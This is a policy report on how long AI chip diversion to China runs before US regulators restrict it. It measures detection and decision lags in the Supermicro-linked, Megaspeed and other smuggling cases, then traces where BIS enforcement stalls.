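# Delay in enforcing AI chip export controls: how long diversion runs before regulators respond, and how to shorten it

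## How chip export controls work and where delay enters

The United States requires companies to obtain a government licence before they send the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and several dozen other countries. AI chips are processors that do the calculations needed to train and run AI models, and data centres use thousands of them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips at issue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, first imposed the chip controls in October 2022. Buyers in China have continued to obtain restricted chips through intermediaries, probably on a scale that significantly undermines the controls, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center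 for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The movement of a controlled item to a buyer, country or use that the rules do not permit is usually called diversion. Officials tend to learn of a diversion some time after it starts and to act on it later still, and chips can keep moving in the meantime.

The US government justifies the controls on military grounds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original rule, argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists specific Chinese uses, including military planning and logistics, radar, jamming, and calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. According to the Congressional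 Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the controls also aim to thwart China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial advances in chips and AI serve military purposes. Under that policy, chips sold to an ordinary Chinese technology company could also benefit the military, which helps explain why the controls cover whole countries and every company headquartered in them.

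### Which chips, and for whom

Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on its performance. The main control covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, more than three times the threshold. The control also covers chips that score as little as 1,600 if their performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could avoid the control by splitting one large chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, for the customer to link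 together.

A licence requirement lets exporters apply for permission to sell, but BIS still reviews most applications for China under a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for some chips case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). These chips, which include Nvidia's H200, score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

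Whether a seller needs a licence also depends on the destination. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which sellers need a licence for advanced chips. BIS added five of them (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) only in November 2026, because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies with US headquarters can still receive chips in those five without a licence, on condition of monthly reports. In the rest of the world, the requirement depends on the buyer's ownership. A seller needs a licence to supply any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company takes delivery. That rule dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*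 (2026) after exporters asked whether it was still in force.

Until very recently, these controls covered only the physical movement of chips, so a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre abroad without ever possessing a chip. This arrangement is known as remote access. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover it because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, sellers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides companies from the embargoed countries with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

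### The list, the warnings, the checks and the penalties

The Entity List is the US government's public list naming foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. BIS can also list an address where the risk of diversion is high. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, listing an organisation requires reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a name by majority vote, and it must vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless all members agree to wait. A department that disagrees with the result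 can appeal, ultimately to the President. BIS can also act less publicly by notifying an individual seller that sales to a particular customer now need a licence. Officials can give this notice orally but must follow it with a written version within two working days.

BIS's May 2025 guidance for sellers lists eleven "red flags", signs that a customer may be a conduit for diversion. They include a customer that never received advanced chips before October 2022, an unknown installation address, a consignee such as a freight forwarder with no evident need for large numbers of chips, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. The guidance adds no new prohibition. The law already forbids sellers to proceed with "knowledge" of a violation, which includes awareness of a high probability of one, and sellers may not "self-blind" to avoid having that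 knowledge. The red flags make it harder for a seller to claim plausibly that it did not know.

Officials also check in person who holds an item and what it is used for. These "end-use checks" include both checks before licensing and verifications after shipment (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 1,840 of them in 73 countries, covering all controlled goods, not just chips. Only 54 took place before shipment. The other 97 percent could reveal a diversion but came too late to stop the shipment being inspected.

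Penalties come at the end of the enforcement process. They may deter other sellers, but they do not recover the diverted chips. In the same year, BIS completed 53 administrative cases with about $108 million in civil penalties, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. Defendants in one pending chip case face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

### Why third countries and resellers matter

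US export law continues to apply to a controlled chip after it is sold abroad, so a company in Malaysia that ships a controlled server on to China needs a US licence, just as an exporter in California would. This is hard to enforce because a chip typically passes from its designer to a server builder, then perhaps to a distributor and a reseller, before it reaches the company that will run it. Each seller deals with the next buyer and may know little about the one after that.

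CNAS considered two large-scale diversion routes the most likely. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, a real cloud-computing company that its owners set up as a front buys in bulk directly from server builders or chip makers and re-exports part of what it receives. This second route is harder to spot because the company has a data centre and a plausible reason to want thousands of chips.

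Before November 2026, a sale to a locally owned company in Singapore or Malaysia generally needed no licence, so the government's first chance to notice a problem came after delivery. CNAS therefore proposed that BIS require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, so that officials could track the hardware after it left the United States. The monthly reports introduced by the November rule partly do this. They must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But they cover only licence-exempt shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five new countries.

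### A common timeline

Diversion cases vary, but they all fit a timeline of six events. The first diverted shipment goes out, an official comes to suspect it, and an investigation follows. The supplier stops selling to the buyer, either by its own choice or because the government has contacted it. The authorities impose a binding restriction on the buyer, typically an Entity List entry, and eventually someone may pay a penalty. The order can vary (some suppliers stop only when the restriction compels them to), and some cases never reach the end.

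A channel is a particular set of buyers, intermediaries and routes used to divert chips. Detection lag is the time from a channel's first diverted shipment to when officials first suspect the channel. Decision lag is the time from that suspicion to a binding restriction on the buyer. Enforcement lag is the sum of the two. Penalty lag is the time from a violation to its punishment. The table applies these terms to an invented company, Firm A, which operates a data centre in a third country and sends part of its hardware on to China.

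| Month | Event | Lag that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First diverted shipment | |
| 9 | A visiting official finds fewer servers than the invoices show | Detection lag: 9 months |
| 11 | BIS opens an investigation | |
| 16 | Firm A's supplier stops selling to it | |
| 21 | BIS adds Firm A to the Entity List | Decision lag: 12 months; enforcement lag: 21 months |
| 45 | A court fines the intermediary that arranged the shipments | Penalty lag: 45 months, counted from the first shipment |

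Rule lag is the time from the first known use of an evasion route to a rule or guidance that addresses that route. It is measured separately because it applies to a method rather than a company. Suppose another company had used Firm A's method six months before Firm A did, and BIS published a warning about it in month 18. The rule lag would be 24 months, whatever happened to either company.

The supplier's decision in month 16 should be recorded separately because it can stop the flow of chips before the law does. If Firm A had one supplier, the chips stopped five months earlier than the enforcement lag suggests. If it had several, the others could keep selling until month 21 as long as they didn't know about the diversion. Likewise, an individual notice from BIS to one seller binds only that seller. Measurements of real cases should record the date of such a notice but count the decision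 lag until a restriction binds every seller.

Real dates are also less certain than these. The first diverted shipment is only the earliest one that investigators have found, so a measured detection lag is a minimum. Officials seldom announce when they first became suspicious, so outsiders usually have to use the first public trace of their interest, which may come months later. That error overstates the detection lag and understates the decision lag, making the government look slow to notice diversion when it was in fact slow to act. It doesn't affect the enforcement lag, which depends only on the dates of the first diverted shipment and the restriction, so the enforcement lag is safer for comparing cases. Where no restriction has yet followed, the enforcement lag is at least the time elapsed since the first known diverted shipment.

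### What officials must know before they act

Performance thresholds, the Entity List and guidance require different amounts of information before they can work. To apply a threshold, officials need to know a chip's properties, which the designer can calculate before selling any and which don't depend on whether the buyer is honest. A threshold can therefore be in force before the first shipment, though a designer may respond with a chip that falls just below it. Delay is still possible between the announcement of a rule and the date it takes effect. When companies complained that the 2022 controls had come in too abruptly, BIS replied that a six-month grace period would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

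BIS can add an organisation to the Entity List only after identifying it and gathering some facts about it. According to BIS's *Entity List*, the agency created the list in 1997 to tell the public about organisations that had already engaged in risky activities. The grounds for listing have since widened, but a newly formed company still has no record to examine. Listed companies can also change their names. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 because the company had changed its name, according to Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that a company's listing has traditionally not covered its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS has a rule that would cover companies at least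 half owned by listed parties, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

Regulators can write guidance without knowing a diverter's name, but they need a pattern of behaviour, which they get by studying past diversions. BIS presented its 2025 red flags as a response to schemes it had identified. A pattern drawn from too few cases would also flag many honest customers. Plenty of legitimate data-centre companies bought their first advanced chips after October 2022, because that is when demand for AI took off, and each of them matches the first red flag on the list. Regulators therefore have reason to wait for more evidence, and waiting adds to the rule lag.

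Officials do not need proof of a crime to add a party to the Entity List. The legal test includes a significant risk of future involvement, and obstructing an end-use check can be sufficient grounds. BIS says it may list foreign parties "even where no violation of the EAR [the export regulations] occurs". The committee partly chooses how much evidence to require beyond the legal minimum, so it partly controls the length of the decision lag.

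The November 2026 rule departs from the usual pattern when a foreign data centre cannot or will not say enough about who owns its customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law then presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use, so the seller needs a licence. National Law Review describes the provision more mildly, as a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead. Under either reading, the missing information is enough to hold up a sale, even if no party is on a list and there is no earlier case to learn from. This depends on sellers asking about ownership, however, and a well-prepared front company will have an answer ready.

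## How long known diversion channels ran

Outsiders can date only a few diversion channels, and they have to rely on documents written for other purposes. Two cases are documented well enough to follow from start to finish. One concerns servers (the computers that fill data centres) built by Supermicro, an American company that puts Nvidia chips in many of its products. The other concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Both cases rest on allegations, which the defendants in the first case and Megaspeed deny.

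In the Supermicro-linked case, BIS asked the supplier to stop shipping to the buyer roughly 14 to 20 months after the alleged diversion began. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List 23 to 35 months after opening an investigation into it. The first figure is mostly time before the diversion was detected, and the second is entirely time regulators took to decide on a response, so the two are not estimates of the same delay.

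### Dating a channel from public documents

An indictment is usually the fullest source, because prosecutors state the period of the alleged offence and often date individual orders, shipments and audits. The start of that period can be vague, though. In the Supermicro-linked indictment, the alleged sales run from "about 2024", according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

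Official statements are shorter, and officials write them with an audience in mind. The Commerce and Justice departments described their Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026, two days after a senator accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company, according to MeriTalk. They specified the months in which the 2025 events occurred, but only the year in which the investigation opened.

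Import records can show when a buyer's purchases rose and fell, even if neither the buyer nor the supplier wants to disclose it. But customs officers record the category of goods, not the chip model, and a record of goods entering Thailand does not show whether they later left.

Purchases inside China are limited evidence of timing, because a tender shows that somebody in China had a chip by a certain date but not when the chip crossed the border. In *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, Baptista, Potkin and Cherney reviewed hundreds of Chinese tender documents for Reuters. They found ten institutions that had obtained restricted Nvidia chips between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, after the United States widened its controls on 17 November. The reporters could not establish whether the eleven sellers were using up stock from before the ban, and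 Nvidia said that the products had been widely available until then, so the purchases do not show that a new channel was running within three days.

Since most of these dates are imprecise, the safest method is to take the earliest and latest possible date for each event and calculate the shortest and longest possible gaps between them. For example, if an investigation opened "in 2024", it began between 1 January and 31 December, so a listing on 23 November 2026 came 23 to 35 months later. Giving only the midpoint, 29 months, would wrongly suggest that people outside the government know exactly when the investigation began.

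### The Supermicro-linked case

US prosecutors allege that a Supermicro co-founder, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy servers in its own name and pass them on to customers in China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. All three defendants have pleaded not guilty.

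Prosecutors call the buyer only "Company-1". Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. As of May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of anything, and Bloomberg could not reach it for comment. Supermicro is not a defendant either. In *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) called the company a victim of schemes that deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities.

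Company-1's purchases from Supermicro totaled $2.5 billion, and the Justice Department alleges that the purchases as a whole served the scheme. The department gives no total in its summary for the servers that reached China. Its only figure for diverted servers covers late April to mid-May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China.

The summary also gives no date for the first diverted shipment, so the start date has to be inferred from the buyer's growth. Company-1 brought Supermicro nearly $100 million in revenue in a period that ended in June 2024. Bloomberg treats this as one quarter's revenue, while *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) gives $99.7 million for the whole fiscal year. Either way, Company-1 was already buying heavily by the end of June 2024. If those purchases were part of the scheme, as prosecutors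 allege, the channel opened between January and June of that year.

Supermicro's compliance staff reacted first, auditing the buyer and pausing shipments in October 2024 because sales had grown so rapidly. OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply at that time, according to trade records Bloomberg examined. Prosecutors allege that the defendants undermined the audit. Shipments resumed, and imports began to recover in 2025. The compliance staff paused shipments again in April but soon lifted the hold. Imports climbed steeply in April and May, shortly before a planned US licence requirement for Thailand.

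The alleged $510 million diversion, equal to a fifth of what Company-1 bought in two years, took place around the time of that second pause or just after it. By then the supplier had already stopped shipping once because it was worried, and roughly half a year had passed.

In August 2025 the compliance staff carried out another audit, and the defendants allegedly deceived them again. Several days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. This request is the first public sign that officials were suspicious, and it puts the detection lag at roughly 14 to 20 months, though the true figure may well be lower if BIS was already watching the buyer. The request came ten months after Supermicro's first pause, in October 2024. It is not public whether Supermicro told BIS about its concerns in that time, so the delay could have come from BIS being slow to decide or from the warning not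 reaching BIS sooner.

BIS sent an officer to inspect the servers in December 2025, and prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived this officer too. The hold on Supermicro's shipments was already in place, so a false result could not restart them. If BIS had waited for the result before asking for the hold, the channel could have stayed open for about four more months, and perhaps longer if the officer had found no problems.

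A grand jury returned the indictment on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, while the hold was still in force. The hold had kept Supermicro's servers from the buyer for almost seven months with no public sign that the government had acted, so an outsider assessing the channel in February 2026 would have counted it as unrestricted.

The end of the decision lag is harder to date, because a request to one seller leaves all the others free to sell. Bloomberg reported no wider restriction on the buyer in May 2026. If Company-1 is indeed Thai, a wider restriction came on 19 November 2026, when the new licence requirement for Thailand took effect. That rule binds every seller, though it was not aimed at Company-1. Counting to that date gives a decision lag of about 15 months and an enforcement lag of 29 to 35 months, although the supplier at the centre of the case had stopped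 shipping more than a year earlier.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company, set up a unit in Singapore, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By mid-2024, Megaspeed had committed to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year. The company says it complies with all applicable US and local laws (Pereira, 2026, *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns*).

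The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to the joint statement reported by the Hindustan Times. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed an executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

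The decision lag was therefore 23 to 35 months. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* describes the investigation as nearly two years old at the time of the listing. That would put its start near the end of 2024 and the lag near the bottom of the range, but the two departments have not confirmed the month it began. The listing came about 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling. Members of the administration have since blamed one another for the delay.

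The detection lag is almost impossible to measure, because nobody in government has publicly alleged a first diverted shipment. The dates give only an upper limit. A channel cannot be older than the company that runs it, so if Megaspeed did divert chips, officials became suspicious less than 24 months after the diversion began, and possibly within weeks. BIS did not need a dated shipment to act. It justified the listing by citing the "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

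#### Did the purchases continue after June 2025?

Nvidia's decision did not cut Megaspeed off, according to the New York Times, so the listing 17 months later was more than a formality. More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, which summarises the Times's findings. The shippers described most of it as containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced.

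The evidence that the hardware arrived is fairly strong. The reporters worked from shipping records and internal Nvidia documents, and gave Nvidia some of the records to examine. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued. Its general counsel has said only that the voluntary block remains in place.

Who sold the hardware is less clear. Nvidia's list applies only to its own sales, not to those of companies further down the supply chain, so the general counsel's statement and the shipping records could both be accurate. Some deliveries may also have filled orders from before June 2025. Sales to Malaysian companies did not yet generally require a licence.

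Deliveries to Malaysia do not in themselves amount to diversion. A person familiar with a visit to a Malaysian data centre told the New York Times that Megaspeed engineers were working there with Blackwell chips, so at least some of the hardware may have stayed where it was supposed to be. This has only limited bearing on the measurement of delay. Megaspeed, while under investigation for diversion, kept receiving the most advanced chips for about eight months after its main supplier had decided to stop selling to it. Using the date of that decision as the end of the channel would therefore place the end at least that much too early.

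#### What changed on 23 November

Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the listing took effect when the government put the rule on public inspection, before its formal publication, scheduled for 25 November. Shipments already on their way could still be lawfully delivered under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days, by 23 December.

BIS listed three companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. They include Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Another is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

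The country-wide licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had taken effect four days before the listing, so this channel was already partly restricted. The listing extended the licence requirement for Megaspeed to every item under the US export regulations, and BIS will now presume that it should refuse any application to supply the company.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and BIS left out the footnote it has used in other listings to reach foreign-made goods. BIS rejects this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already applies US controls to advanced chips wherever they are made, which seems to answer McGuire's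 objection for those chips. If McGuire were right, the date of the country-wide rule would be the better end point for the decision lag, which would change the lag by four days.

The two cases compare as follows. Every figure in the middle column assumes that the prosecutors' account is true.

| Interval | Supermicro-linked case | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the alleged channel to first known official suspicion | 14–20 months | Less than 24 months, if there was diversion |
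| Official suspicion to the main supplier's stop | None visible | 5–18 months |
| Official suspicion to a restriction on every seller | About 15 months, if the buyer is Thai | 23–35 months |
| Supplier's stop to the last known delivery | No later delivery reported | About 8 months |

In both cases, the longest wait after officials became suspicious was for a rule that bound all sellers. The supplier stopped selling much sooner. That halt seems to have held in the Supermicro-linked case, where BIS backed it, but hardware kept reaching Megaspeed after its supplier's voluntary halt.

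### Other prosecutions

The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, so there are few other cases to compare with these two. Three of them have dates clear enough for the comparison.

Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) covers the case of ALX Solutions, a small California company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a second case, an investigation the government calls Operation Gatekeeper. The dates for that case come from the department's complaint against one defendant, Yuan. The third case involves three men whose alleged conspiracy began in 2023, according to Lucas's *‘Do Not Mention China’* (2026).

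| Case | Alleged start | First known arrest or charge | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | 2 August 2025 | 33–34 months |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Yuan) | 1 November 2023 | 28 November 2025 | 25 months |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 2023 | 25 March 2026 | 27–39 months |
| Supermicro-linked, for comparison | January–June 2024 | 19 March 2026 | 21–27 months |

These intervals run from the start of the alleged conduct to when a response became public. They are not strictly enforcement lags, because an arrest removes a person from a channel but does not restrict the buyer. The intervals are fairly similar, at about two to three years, even though the cases differ greatly in size.

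The ALX case is the clearest example of a long-running diversion channel. The founders set up the company shortly after BIS began to require licences, and the Justice Department alleges that it exported chips from October 2022 until July 2025, the month before the arrests. If so, the channel ran for almost the entire time the controls had been in force. Officials found at least 20 relevant shipments in export and business records.

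The 27 to 39 months for Zheng, Kelly and English measure how long the men were free to keep trying, rather than how long a diversion channel ran, and perhaps no chips moved at all. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that employees at one of the companies involved in a planned sale became suspicious, and the seller put the order on hold and refunded the money. In April 2024 one defendant allegedly tried again, asking for 500 H100 chips for another company in Thailand. Bloomberg describes the scheme as thwarted. Border officers detained one defendant's phone and laptop on 13 February 2026, and prosecutors announced the charges less than six weeks later.

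Officials sometimes reach the chips before they are exported. The government is seeking forfeiture of 50 Nvidia H200 chips that a Florida man named Ho and several others allegedly meant to export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme.

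When prosecutors give no start date, the date a chip first shipped limits how long a channel could have been diverting it. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers with Blackwell chips into China. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell around the end of 2024, so the channel could have handled those chips for at most about 20 months. The people behind it may have been moving older chips for longer.

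### How long punishment takes

None of these intervals includes the wait for a penalty. In Operation Gatekeeper, one defendant was due for sentencing in February 2026, while Yuan and another defendant were still awaiting the next stage of their cases. The trial of the Supermicro co-founder has been postponed until at least March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Even with an immediate conviction and sentence, the penalty lag in that case would be at least 32 months.

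Settlements with large companies have taken longer still. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, settled in February 2026 over shipments that began in March 2021, a penalty lag of 59 months. Bosch, the German engineering group, settled in June 2026 over shipments that began in September 2020, a lag of 69 months. Neither company sells the AI chips at issue here, but both cases went through the same enforcement system.

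Five-year lags occurred before the AI chip controls. Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, in sales that Gerut dates from September 2001 to March 2003. The company settled with the government in September 2006, 60 months after the first sale and 42 months after the last. Because these figures differ, it helps to state which shipment the count starts from. Counting from the first matches the definition of the other lags, but it makes enforcement look slow when a company broke the rules for years, even if the authorities acted quickly once it stopped.

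Penalty lag is also a poor measure of how long a channel ran. Iran-bound sales through Supermicro's distributor had ended three and a half years before anyone paid a fine. The lag does indicate how distant a penalty looks to a manager deciding whether to approve a doubtful order.

### Errors in the measured lags

The cases above include only channels that officials found, and analysts can estimate the size of undetected channels only indirectly. Leaving out undetected channels makes enforcement look faster than it is, because channels that take longer to find are more likely to be missing from the count.

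A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose four channels opened in January 2024, and the government will take 12, 24, 40 and 60 months to restrict them, an average of 34 months. By early December 2026, 35 months later, it has restricted only the first two, so an observer who counts only those calculates an average of 18 months. An observer who knows about the other two can count them as "35 months so far", which gives an average of at least 26.5 months, still too low but much closer. Nobody can make this correction for a channel they don't know about.

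The same effect can make enforcement seem to be getting faster when it isn't. A channel that opened in January 2026 can appear in the record today only if officials caught it within 11 months, so recent channels will always seem to have short lags. A fairer test would take the known channels that opened in a given year and measure the share restricted within, say, 18 months. The six US investigations on record are still too few to do this with confidence.

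The known cases may be unusual in other ways. Company-1 drew attention because its purchases grew so fast, and a buyer that ordered modest amounts from several suppliers might not have triggered an audit. Prosecutors also need defendants they can reach. In the Supermicro-linked case, the FBI could arrest two of the accused men in California. A channel run entirely from abroad might never lead to an indictment, which would leave outsiders without a detailed chronology.

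Uncertain start dates cause a different kind of error. The estimate for the Supermicro-linked case ranges from 14 to 20 months entirely because the first shipment is dated only to a six-month window. The court record at trial could narrow that window or move the start date earlier.

Some buyers, however, lost their supply sooner because suppliers or officials acted quietly. A study that relied on Entity List dates would overstate how long those buyers kept their supply, and it would miss the hold on Company-1 altogether.

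But the $800 million of deliveries to Malaysia suggests that a quiet stop should not be taken on trust either. Import records are the best available check, and they can also cast doubt on who deserves credit for a stop. OBON's imports of AI servers had already slowed again before the August 2025 audit and the BIS hold that followed. The buyer may have had all it wanted, or it may have moved its orders up to the spring because of the planned licence requirement. In either case, the hold came after the largest known shipments, and it is hard to say how many further sales it prevented.

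The allegations could also turn out to be wrong, which would affect some figures more than others. If a jury acquits the Supermicro-linked defendants because no diversion took place, the detection lag of 14 to 20 months would be meaningless, since there was nothing to detect. A similar finding about Megaspeed would not change its decision lag. The government suspected the company in 2024 and restricted it in November 2026, whether or not the suspicion was correct.

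## Where the months go between suspicion and restriction

Once officials suspect a buyer, the case normally goes through six steps before a restriction binds every seller. BIS turns a tip or a pattern in trade data into an investigation, asks suppliers for their records and sends an officer to inspect the goods. Prosecutors may take over the criminal side. A committee of departments votes on a listing, and BIS publishes it. The order can vary, and the committee is not legally required to wait for the earlier steps if it has specific facts to go on.

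| Step | Who decides | What they need | Why it can take months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip or data signal | BIS analysts | A reason to look further | Manual searches of millions of records |
| Request for company records | BIS investigators | An open inquiry | Suppliers may not track indirect sales |
| End-use check | BIS, with the host government's cooperation | A shipment worth inspecting | Few officers, scheduling, slow follow-up |
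| Referral to prosecutors | BIS and the Justice Department | Signs of a crime | Gathering proof for a trial |
| Vote on a listing | The End-User Review Committee | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Disagreement, or no vote at all |
| Publication | BIS | A committee decision | Usually takes only days |

Delay at these steps has three main causes. BIS may lack staff, investigators may deliberately hold back to protect a criminal case, or senior officials may not want the restriction. Anyone trying to shorten the decision lag needs to know which cause applies, because hiring more inspectors won't help if senior officials don't want the restriction.

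### From a signal to an inspection

BIS analysts rely heavily on searching trade records by hand. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, found that the analysts' software could not combine data sources or flag risky shipments automatically. One analyst looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or did not use BIS's own criteria for choosing targets.

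An investigator with an open case can then ask suppliers who bought what. In the Megaspeed case, BIS took between four and 17 months after opening the investigation to ask Nvidia for its sales records. The Commerce and Justice departments have not said what investigators did in the meantime. Indirect sales are harder to trace, because a chip designer may not know where a server builder's products end up. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* cites a Bloomberg analysis of trade records, which indicated that Nvidia had missed 50,000 units sold through hardware partners when it counted Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not disclose how many chips it found.

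For an end-use check, an analyst picks the shipment and a BIS officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government. The officer recommends one of three ratings: "favorable", "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check. A supervisor makes the final decision.

Host governments can delay checks. At a House hearing in February 2026, lawmakers asked David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, about delays in China. Peters said he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests blocked for long periods but agreed that waiting a year would be unreasonable, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Singapore does not seem to have caused much delay in the Megaspeed case, since its officers joined the inspection a month after BIS asked for Nvidia's records. The United States may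 have been slower to help Singapore. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, cites two unnamed sources who described limited American cooperation when Singapore tried to trace server shipments.

An inspection has no consequences until an analyst records the result and acts on it. BIS guidance gives analysts ten days to submit a favorable result to a supervisor and five days for any other. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on shipments to China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open more than a year. In 13 cases analysts had not put a company with an unsatisfactory result on BIS's internal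 watch list, and in five they had not opened a lead for investigators. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. These checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, so they show how BIS handles results in general, not how it handles chip cases in third countries.

The Russia audit found similar delays. BIS promptly added the companies to the watch list in 26 of 94 unverified checks, took more than a year in 23 and never added them in 15. The slowest addition took 706 days, although BIS told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that additions should take only days. BIS attributed the delays to the workload from the new Russia sanctions.

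Adding companies to the watch list faster might not have helped much with chips, however. Companies on the list face closer scrutiny when they apply for a licence, and until November 2026 most sales of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand did not need one. A buyer there could have been on the list for years without its orders being affected.

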